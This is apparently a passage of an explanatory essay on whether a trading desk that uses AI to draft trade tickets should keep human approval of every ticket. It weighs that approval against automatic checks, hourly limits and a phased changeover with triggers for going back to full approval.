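The bad day is the best argument for keeping universal approval. An approver who sees all 60 wrong tickets and catches only 30% of them still stops 18, and she would probably have the AI drafting switched off after the first few. People can notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. Approvers also lose practice if they see only a tenth of the tickets. Universal approval also limits the damage from a runaway program, since a person clicking every four seconds can release at most 900 tickets an hour, though a programmed hourly limit is more reliable.

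*Illusion of Control*, a conference paper on generative AI in finance, argues against requiring human approval of every ticket. It proposes automatic circuit breakers, constraints that people approve in advance and systems that send only ambiguous cases to a person. Its historical cases include Knight and the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. These cases are good evidence that people can't step in fast enough once a high-speed program goes wrong. They are much weaker evidence against approving tickets beforehand, because nobody at Knight had to approve the faulty orders. Knight's automatic controls also failed, so replacing people with software doesn't guarantee safety.

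Whether to keep universal approval depends mostly on the number of tickets and the work needed to check each one. The gas trader who agreed a deal two minutes ago can check the ticket in seconds and should keep doing so. A desk that sells a few barrier options a day should also have a person look at each one. At the invented desk, one approver can't check every ticket properly. If small, fully checked tickets no longer need approval there, the desk loses little protection on an ordinary day, and the approver has time to examine the tickets most likely to be wrong.

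The desk should make the change gradually. For three months, it can run the automatic checks in the background while people still approve every ticket. At 2.4 wrong tickets a day, about 150 errors would occur in that time, though some may never be found. If an approver stops an error that the checks missed, the desk should either add a rule to catch it or keep sending that kind of ticket to a person.

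The redesigned step also needs a way to return to universal approval. The FSB's draft suggests setting triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another when performance changes. The hypothetical desk could go back to approving every ticket if the number of mismatches doubles in a day or the random sample turns up two errors in a week. But one approver can properly check only 40 tickets an hour, so the AI would have to slow down to that rate until somebody found the fault.
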